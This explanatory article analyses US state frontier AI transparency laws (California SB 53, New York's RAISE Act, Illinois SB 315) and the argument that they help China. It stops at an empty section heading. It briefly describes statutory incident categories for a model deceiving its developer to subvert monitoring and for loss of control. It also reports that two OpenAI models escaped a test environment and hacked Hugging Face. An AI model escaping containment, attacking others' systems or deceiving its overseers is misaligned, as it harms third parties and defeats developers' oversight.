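# Frontier AI transparency laws and the objection that they help China

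## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

Frontier AI transparency laws are U.S. state statutes that require developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Three states have passed one. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, though two of its main duties do not apply until 2028. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the White House has urged it to override the state laws.

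Opponents say these laws slow American companies down but do not bind their Chinese rivals, or that they make American companies give away useful information. Whether either complaint holds depends a good deal on who has to file what, with whom, and by when.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, a much more demanding bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the earlier bill's terms. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training, including a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Outside auditors would have checked compliance.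 A developer whose model did damage could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost of training it, or 30% for a repeat offense.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI systems behave. He then asked a group of experts for a better approach. The group, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, published its final report in June 2025.

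The experts argued for disclosure because developers know far more than anyone else about what their models can do and what might go wrong. Their report compared this with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. It recommended that companies disclose the risks they find and the measures they take, and that the state collect incident reports, which would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for everyone else.

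Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out those recommendations, and lawmakers then narrowed it further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

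His earlier complaint about size also applies to SB 53, which selects models by scale too, but a badly drawn line now has smaller consequences. It could have blocked the release of a harmless model under SB 1047, whereas under SB 53 it either makes a company file some unnecessary paperwork or lets a risky model be released without any.

### Whom the two thresholds catch

All three laws use the same two thresholds, one for computation and one for revenue. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

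The laws use training computation as a proxy for capability, which nobody can measure reliably before a model exists. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reasoned that AI progress has come mostly from scaling up, so the most advanced models at any time are generally those trained with the most computation. A company can also estimate its computation before training, and so find out early whether the law will apply. But training keeps getting more efficient. The committee acknowledged that a model capable of catastrophic harm may eventually need less computation than it does now, and the European Union's AI Act already sets its default threshold for "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state figure. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but any change requires new legislation.

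The revenue threshold is meant to spare companies that would struggle to comply. The California Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks too and require more legislation.

In practice, the heavier duties fall on a handful of firms. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register in New York, and 張's Chinese-language news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026) adds Google DeepMind and Meta. A startup that builds an app on somebody else's model has no duties under these laws. The maker of a specialized model, such as one for designing proteins, is also exempt because the definition covers only models built for general use. New York also exempts academic research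 at its accredited universities.

It is less clear whether the laws cover companies that fine-tune other people's models. In *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the law firm Cooley advises them to check whether they fall within the law. The California and New York definitions of a frontier developer depend on the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use, which seems to exclude anyone who adapts an existing model with little computing. Neither threshold refers to where a company has its headquarters.

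### SB 53, duty by duty

Nearly all of SB 53 depends on its definition of *catastrophic risk*, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and falls in a company's share price. The law mostly does not cover deepfakes, biased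 hiring software or lost jobs.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten topics the framework must cover. They include the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) from theft, and how it handles risks from models that its own staff use. The company decides what to write on each topic. The statute sets no minimum standard of safety, so a vague or lax framework might well pass, but once a company has published a commitment, breaking it is a violation.

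The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may not learn of a weakened commitment until weeks after the company adopts it.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and restrictions, a website and a way to contact the developer. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took to follow their framework. The "system cards" that the main labs already publish with new models can satisfy the requirement. Companies may redact trade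 secrets and security-sensitive details.

SB 53 treats a model as released when it is made available to a third party, so a model that a company keeps for its own researchers needs no transparency report. Instead, a large frontier developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer picks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this particularly important because the most serious risks may appear well before release. How much Cal OES learns will depend on how much the developer chooses to assess and how much of that it includes in the summary.

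**Incident reports.** All frontier developers, large or not, must report *critical safety incidents* to Cal OES. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside any test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

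Under SB 53, stolen weights and loss of control are reportable only if someone is killed or injured. If foreign spies copied a leading model's weights and nobody was physically harmed, the law would not by itself require the company to report the theft. Catastrophic harm is also reportable, and it can consist of property damage alone if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Deception by a model is the only listed incident that is reportable before any harm occurs. Lawmakers narrowed some of the categories from earlier drafts, limiting them to events that cause actual harm.

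The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. By the committee's reading, it must still report to Cal OES within the 15 days. Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but from 2027 Cal OES must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary with names removed. Cal OES may let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead if there is one at least as strict.

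**Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not prevent employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from speaking up, or punish them for it, when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway.

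SB 53's employee protections use a wider definition of a critical safety incident than its rules on reporting to Cal OES. The wider definition covers stolen weights when the result is property damage rather than injury, and it covers general-purpose models below the computation threshold. It helps determine which employees are protected but does not expand what the company must report.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their framework. A reasonable statement made in good faith does not violate these rules, even if it turns out to be wrong.

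A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a broken framework commitment. Only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause names only large ones, so smaller developers face no fine under that clause for failing to report.

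### How New York came to copy California

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 looked more like SB 1047. According to Cooley, it banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required a yearly independent audit, and set penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It covered companies based on their spending on computation, and it also covered certain models made by "distillation", which means training one model on the outputs of another. Its list of incidents was also broader and, according to the National Law Review, included theft or escape of model weights, failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use.

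Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise between the two texts, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

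The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word from SB 53. It removes the release ban, the audit requirement, the distillation clause and the act's own whistleblower section. Older summaries, such as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), describe thresholds that will never take effect.

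New York kept or added some provisions that California lacks. Incidents must be reported within 72 hours. Large frontier developers must file an ownership statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which may write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office opened registration in November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James had set up a unit to enforce the act.

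Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Lawmakers started from the same California text but restored the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require such an audit.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
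| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe that one occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
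| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, with a redacted report published |
| Ownership disclosure | None | Every two years, or when details change | Every year, or when details change |
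| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act's requirements, including those on frameworks and transparency reports. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The Illinois General Assembly delayed the framework requirement until 2028 but did not delay the one for transparency reports, so during 2027 large developers will have to summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This probably makes little difference, since California and New York will both require a framework by then.

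### Registration, but no license

None of the three laws requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. The transparency report is due by the time the model is released, so a company can release both at once, and no agency has to read the report first.

The ownership statement required in New York and Illinois is the closest these laws come to a license. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people. It does not have to describe what the model can do or how safe it is, and neither statute provides for an official to approve or refuse the filing. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any fees it owes.

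A company's own framework can still limit what it may release. If the framework commits the company to withhold a model with certain dangerous capabilities until particular safeguards are in place, releasing the model without them breaks the law. The attorney general can seek a penalty, but only after the release.

Governor Hochul has said that New York could go further and require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The additional requirements that the RAISE Act expressly lets the state's new AI oversight office consider are about reporting and publication, so a mandatory shutdown mechanism would probably need a new law.

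## The China-competition objection and its premises

On August 11, 2025, while SB 53 was still before the California legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom. Lehane (2025) argued in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that Chinese companies are "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and "will benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards." He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry, and called it critical that "US-led democratic AI prevails."

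That is most of the China-competition objection in one paragraph, though some critics also worry about what the published documents give away.

Lehane's request was milder than his language. He asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed either the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for national security risks. He did not name SB 53 or ask for a veto. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, which by Lehane's account "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California." For a company about to meet similar duties in Europe, the extra work comes mainly from the differences. One difference, noted in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might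 stand a chance*, is that the European code does not require companies to publish their safety documents in full.

### Who else makes it

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised OpenAI's letter later that month. Its *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* describes SB 53 as one of nearly 50 pending California bills that stand in the way of a federal policy to keep the country ahead "as the AI race with China intensifies."

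David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took up the argument that autumn, and his view of SB 53 hardened over a few months. MeriTalk reported that he at first said the law was not bad by itself and that the problem was 50 states each writing their own reporting rules. By December 16, in The Hugh Hewitt Show's *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (2025), he was calling it "burdensome in and of itself, and now multiplied by 50," and saying that "it could cost us this AI race with China." In January he told an audience at Davos that 1,200 state AI laws could make America lose the race, according to Bove's *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (2026).

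A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked between Sacks's first two statements. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) reported that the draft gave Sacks a role in most of the agency work it called for. The draft described SB 53 as a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" that rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. In December, President Trump signed a version without that passage. The final order kept the language about a race with adversaries and a patchwork of 50 state regimes, as Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order* shows. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who attended the signing, told reporters that "it is pass/fail versus China," according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*.

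Two months later, the White House opposed a Republican bill in Utah, HB 286, which would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans and would have protected whistleblowers. The White House's one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, without giving reasons or mentioning China. White House officials also spoke several times with the sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, but offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable, a source told Axios for its *Scoop* on the dispute. The memo adds no support to the China objection, though competition with China may have motivated it, since that competition underlies much of the agenda the memo cites.

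The bluntest version of the objection came from Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 it set out to keep Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, out of Congress. TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* quotes a statement in which the group's leaders said that laws like his would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership."

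Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, but the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the argument. Pro-safety groups, including one backed by Anthropic, had spent $19 million for Bores, more than the $8 million Fortune (2026) reported from Leading the Future. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted.

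Some of these criticisms were of provisions that lawmakers later removed or clarified. Lehane wrote his letter when SB 53 still required independent audits. R Street complained that it was unclear who would count as a large developer, which the final law settles with its two thresholds. Leading the Future attacked the RAISE Act when the bill still contained its release ban.

### Four claims that run together

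The cost claim is that writing frameworks, assessing risks and filing reports take money and staff time that US companies would otherwise spend on better models. This objection would apply even if only one state had such a law.

Multiplicity is a complaint about the number of laws. Sacks described companies reporting to 50 regulators, with 50 sets of definitions and 50 deadlines. On its a16z policy site, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz contrasts US developers, who must cope with conflicting state laws, with Chinese competitors who "standardize and scale." Someone can hold this view and still like the duties themselves. Omaar (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, wrote that SB 53 would have been "imperfect but genuine progress" as a federal law, but that it does harm by splitting the national market. If she is right, the remedy is a national transparency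 law, which would leave Chinese companies as free as before.

Unequal reach is the claim that the laws bind American companies while Chinese ones ignore them. It matters only if the cost claim is also true, because a company gains no advantage by escaping a duty that costs nothing. Lehane's wording also leaves out any reporting duties Chinese companies might face at home. If a Chinese company disobeyed California's law but had such duties in China, the difference in burden would be smaller than the difference in obedience to US law.

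The leakage claim does not depend on cost, since even a safety report that is cheap to write could give a rival useful information. Companies lobbying against SB 53 cited the risk to trade secrets, along with needless paperwork and conflicting state laws, but according to Transformer they did so mostly in Senator Wiener's office and seldom in public. One of the few public statements appears in the R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, which warns that detailed reports "could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities." The columnist then reveals that ChatGPT largely wrote that passage, and says he can't take issue with its summary. He doesn't say who would exploit the secrets or how, which anyone using leakage as an argument about China would have to explain.

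### The argument, premise by premise

The cost version of the objection needs five premises:

1. State transparency laws impose costs on US frontier developers.
2. Those costs slow the developers' frontier work.
3. Chinese rivals bear no comparable costs, so the US lead over them shrinks.
4. A smaller US lead does serious harm.
5. That harm is greater than the laws' benefits.

If all five premises are true, the laws do more harm than good. Multiplicity is a reason to think the costs in premise 1 are high, and unequal reach makes up most of premise 3. The leakage version replaces the first three premises with two others: that the published documents contain something Chinese developers can use and could not easily learn otherwise, and that using it helps them catch up. It keeps the last two premises. Evidence that compliance is cheap would therefore seriously weaken the cost version but not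 the leakage version.

Nobody quoted above states all five premises. The table shows which ones the main speakers state and which they leave implicit.

| | 1. Costs | 2. Slower work | 3. No comparable Chinese costs | 4. Serious harm | 5. Harm exceeds benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, August 2025 | Stated | Implied by the Space Race analogy | Stated in part: Chinese firms won't obey state law | Stated | Unstated |
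| R Street Institute, August 2025 | Stated | Stated | Implied | Implied | Implied: the problems are hypothetical |
| Draft order, in Broadband Breakfast | Stated | Stated | Implied | Stated | Implied: the risk is speculative |
| Leading the Future, in TechCrunch | Implied | Stated | Implied | Stated | Unstated |
| Sacks on The Hugh Hewitt Show | Stated | Stated, for startups | Implied | Stated | Implied: AI catastrophe is mostly science fiction |

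Sacks's argument for premise 2 is incomplete. He said that "the big tech companies can always afford to comply" and that the rules will hamper startups. OpenAI (2025) similarly conceded in the public version of its letter that large firms can absorb the costs and early-stage teams often cannot. But SB 53's revenue threshold already exempts startups from the heavier duties, so those duties fall mostly on companies that Sacks says can afford them. A defender of the premise would have to show that compliance delays the big laboratories even though they can pay for it, for example by taking up the time of the few researchers who understand a new model.

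Sacks spends the most effort on Premise 4. When Hewitt asked whether the first country to make a breakthrough gains an exponentially growing advantage, Sacks said only that it was possible. His main point was that developers build on the most popular platform, and the ecosystem they create makes it harder for anyone to leave. If that platform is Chinese, he fears, Chinese values will spread with it. This is a reasonable worry about losing the lead, but it doesn't follow that losing a week of it matters much. Nor does that follow from Bessent's description of the race as "pass/fail." In a pass/fail race, a delay does harm only if it is long enough to change who wins. If a longer lead is always better than a shorter one, a short delay does some harm, but not much.

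Under the pass/fail view, the objection succeeds if *p* × *H* is larger than *B*, where *p* is the chance that the laws' delay hands China the win, *H* is the harm if it does, and *B* is the net benefit the laws would otherwise bring. Defenders of the objection can fairly say that *H* is so large that even a tiny *p* is too much, but the same reasoning applies to the improbable disasters the laws address, such as an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes its developer's control. Comparing these risks requires estimates of how much delay the laws cause and how much risk they remove. The statements quoted above include neither. Instead, the draft order and Sacks treat *B* as close to zero because they doubt that the catastrophic risks are real.

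### The fear of heavier rules

Some critics worry less about the present laws than about the ones they expect to follow. According to Sacks, Wiener "has 17 more bills ready to go," and because nearly all the major AI companies are in California, the state's laws would in effect bind the whole country. Lehane warned Newsom against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation." The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 made it much harder to build housing in the state, which OpenAI attributed to lawmakers not understanding the law's broader impacts. Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* draws a similar lesson from California's housing troubles and suggests that this history is why a simple law about catastrophic risk can look so threatening to the industry.

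This argument is separate because it could be right even if the current duties imposed no burden. It holds only if disclosure laws make stricter laws more likely, those stricter laws would be bad, and blocking disclosure is a good way to stop them.

The record so far is mixed on whether transparency laws lead to stricter ones. California and New York both softened their bills, but Illinois then restored audits, and Governor Hochul has talked about kill switches, so the fear has some basis. But each of these steps needs its own vote, and critics can oppose a bad bill when it comes up. Blocking disclosure could also backfire, because legislators without incident reports will probably write the next law in the weeks after a frightening news story.

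### Early replies

Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, answered the objection in an interview with TechCrunch (2025) soon after Newsom signed the bill. He denied that laws like SB 53 would make the United States lose the AI race with China, and said export controls on advanced chips mattered more. He added that companies already did most of what the law required, though some had begun to skimp. OpenAI, for example, had said it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

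Billen's point about existing practice is aimed at premises 1 and 2. If a company already tests its models and publishes the results, the law adds little work. But it also changes little, so Billen needs the part about skimping to explain why the law is worth having. The law is useful mainly when competition tempts a company to skimp on the testing and publishing it promised, which is also when the law might slow the company down.

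His colleague Nathan Calvin questioned the purpose of the race, saying in The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* that some of the companies lobbying hardest against state laws were not even trying to build the kinds of AI that matter for national security. His example was Meta and its endless feeds of AI-generated video. This weakens premise 4 for that kind of product, but not by much for general-purpose models, which can both write video scripts and find software vulnerabilities.

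The New Republic also accused Sacks of contradicting himself by opposing regulation in order to beat China while pushing to sell China advanced AI chips. Sacks told Hewitt that selling older Nvidia chips takes revenue from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei and keeps Chinese programmers dependent on American software. That calculation is open to doubt, but it is consistent with wanting to beat China. Even if it were not, a bad chip policy would not reduce the burden of the transparency laws.

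Other supporters of SB 53 argued that the law would help America compete. In a California State Senate press release, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, said America needs transparency and trust to win the AI race. If people won't use AI they distrust, safety rules could speed up adoption even while they slow research. The idea is plausible, but nobody in this exchange offered evidence for it. A year later, OpenAI was making much the same argument.

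### OpenAI changes sides

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. According to a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. In July, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

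OpenAI fought SB 1047 in 2024, but accounts differ on how hard it resisted SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that the company withheld its support until Newsom had signed the bill. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that it lobbied against the bill. Calvin found OpenAI's talk of supporting the law "a little funny," given how it had behaved at the time.

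The charitable explanation is that OpenAI learned from what had just happened, since its request closely matches those events, down to the third party's security controls. In a September essay, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that "strong safeguards are not a concession against innovation," a year after his letter about the Space Race. He endorsed four more California bills and said that a recent jump in capabilities had led the company to reconsider some that it had not backed before.

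The less charitable explanation is that OpenAI wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed requirements could form a regulatory "moat" around established companies, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

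The revenue threshold weakens the moat theory. If the new duties fell only on large frontier developers, they would burden Google, Meta and Anthropic, which can pay, and spare the upstarts Kimura has in mind. Lehane says he wants frontier rules to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories." The rules would create a moat only if lawmakers lowered the threshold, or if a growing rival crossed it before it could comfortably afford the staff. OpenAI may have other motives too. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, quoted in The Next Web, thought the company was advertising how good its unreleased models were at hacking while taking credit for restraint. On balance, the July hack explains what OpenAI requested better than the moat theory does, but it may not explain the whole change of position, since by August OpenAI had also backed the New York and Illinois laws.

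Whichever explanation is right, the reversal doesn't refute the objection. The five premises are claims about costs, Chinese companies and the value of a lead, and their truth doesn't depend on whether Lehane still believes them. His change of mind is no better a reason to dismiss his 2025 letter to Newsom than a commercial motive was. He has given up the idea that safety rules stand in the way of American leadership, but he still wants state laws to converge on a national standard and still thinks it matters who has the better models. He told the Guardian that many of the open models attackers could use are Chinese and only months behind, and that the country will need "really superior models to fend them off."

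His new position is some evidence against premises 1 and 2, because OpenAI has to comply with these laws and knows what compliance involves. If disclosure were seriously slowing its research, it would be odd for the company to endorse three such laws and ask for more. But its complaint about "great cost and delays" suggests that premise 2 could become true if the laws expand in the way OpenAI now wants, because the cost and delays came from securing and monitoring models, which is much more work than publishing a report.

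Others have not changed their position. In May 2026, Leading the Future was still backing candidates who would pass a national framework that "wins the race against China," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI president Brockman was still among its funders.

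## Compliance costs and the pace of US development

OpenAI's decision to back three of these laws suggests that complying with them doesn't hurt it much. But that is indirect evidence, and the first two premises of the China-competition objection are about how much the duties cost US developers and how much that cost slows their frontier work.

Compliance takes money and staff time. It can also delay a release, or lead managers to withhold a model for fear of a lawsuit. Money is the easiest of these to estimate and probably matters least in a race. A leading developer can easily find another $10 million, but it can't quickly hire a second team that understands an unreleased model.

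### The cost in dollars

The official estimates for SB 53 cover what the state will spend. According to the California Senate's floor analysis, the state's Department of Justice expected to need $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that for eight staff and some outside consultants to review incident reports, investigate companies and enforce the law. The estimate was based on the department receiving the incident reports, but they now go to Cal OES, so part of the cost has presumably moved there.

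These figures are a poor guide to developers' costs, because reading a safety report costs much less than doing the tests behind it. They do suggest that the volume of paperwork is limited, since eight people couldn't keep up with a large number of filings. New York requires large developers to pay a share of the regulator's costs. If the New York office cost the same $2 million a year and five companies split it evenly, each would owe $400,000 a year.

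Industry complaints tend to lack figures. Darren Kimura of AI Squared told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "teams, technology, internal policies, committees to review them" all slow development. That is surely true to some degree, but he didn't estimate how much.

A worked example can at least show how large the cost would have to be before it mattered. Suppose a large frontier developer employs 20 people full time on compliance at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. Both the headcount and the cost per person are assumptions, and $500,000 is twice what California's Justice Department expected to spend per position. The table also includes a deliberately extreme case.

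| Company's annual revenue | 20 staff at $500,000 each ($10 million) | 100 staff at $1 million each ($100 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 2% of revenue | 20% of revenue |
| $10 billion | 0.1% of revenue | 1% of revenue |

Suppose that every compliance dollar comes out of the research budget, that this budget equals the company's revenue, and that progress slows in proportion to the cut in research spending. With 20 compliance staff, the $10 billion company would lose about nine hours of progress a year and the $500 million company about a week. With 100 expensive staff, the larger company would lose under four days and the smaller one more than ten weeks. If research spending is only half of revenue, all these figures double. But a company short of money will cut its least promising projects first, so progress would probably fall by a smaller proportion than spending.

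Ten weeks would hurt, and fixed costs like these are hardest on the smallest company the law covers. But the US lead over China depends on the top companies, which earn far more than $500 million.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of covered companies at about five to eight, so $10 million each would total $50–80 million a year across the industry. At least one existing model almost certainly reaches the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, although Brookings states that none does. If Brookings were right, no company would have anything to pay yet, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI used about 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, which it launched in February 2025.

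Some costs may fall on companies the law doesn't cover. According to Brookings, some venture capitalists worry that startups will face indirect pressure to comply, and some observers expect companies to stay just below a threshold to avoid the law's requirements. Saving $10 million would be a bad reason for a company approaching $500 million in revenue to stop growing. A company that wants to lead the field would have even less reason to deliberately train a smaller model.

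### What developers were already doing

Only the extra work counts as a cost of the law. If a company would have employed 15 of those 20 people anyway, SB 53 costs it $2.5 million a year, not $10 million.

Anthropic relied on this point when it endorsed the bill. According to Semafor, the company said SB 53 would simply formalize processes that it and other AI developers already followed. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called the requirements on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing." Brookings is a little more guarded, describing much of the law as codifying practices that the major companies already claim to follow. Compliance would cost more for a company that claimed to follow these practices but did not.

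Neither Anthropic nor the Secure AI Project is neutral. The Secure AI Project wanted its bill to pass, and Anthropic already produced its own safety reports, so a law that made competitors write them too would add relatively little to its costs. But the part of the claim about existing documents is easy to check. The main labs were publishing safety frameworks and system cards before any state required them.

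The stronger reply to Anthropic is that a law makes a voluntary practice harder to abandon. Anthropic said that without the law, companies might put growth ahead of safety and transparency. Like Adam Billen's point about skimping, this implies that the law burdens companies most when competition is fiercest. A company loses the freedom to stop the practice, which could be worth far more to it than $10 million if a rival were a few weeks behind.

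SB 53 restricts a company's freedom to cut safety testing less than it might seem, because the company may rewrite its own framework. A company that believed Chinese developers were catching up could cut its testing substantially, as long as it changed the framework first, explained the change publicly and reported honestly on the remaining testing. It would face embarrassment and awkward questions. It would still have to publish a framework and summarize its risk assessments when it released a major model, but these tasks cost less than the testing.

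SB 53 takes away a developer's option to cut back on safety practices in secret. Critics would have a stronger argument if they focused on that loss rather than on paperwork. Payroll costs don't capture it, and it applies even to large developers that already follow the practices the law requires. But critics would still have to explain why a company would want to cut back secretly when it could do so openly.

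### Staff time, release dates and caution

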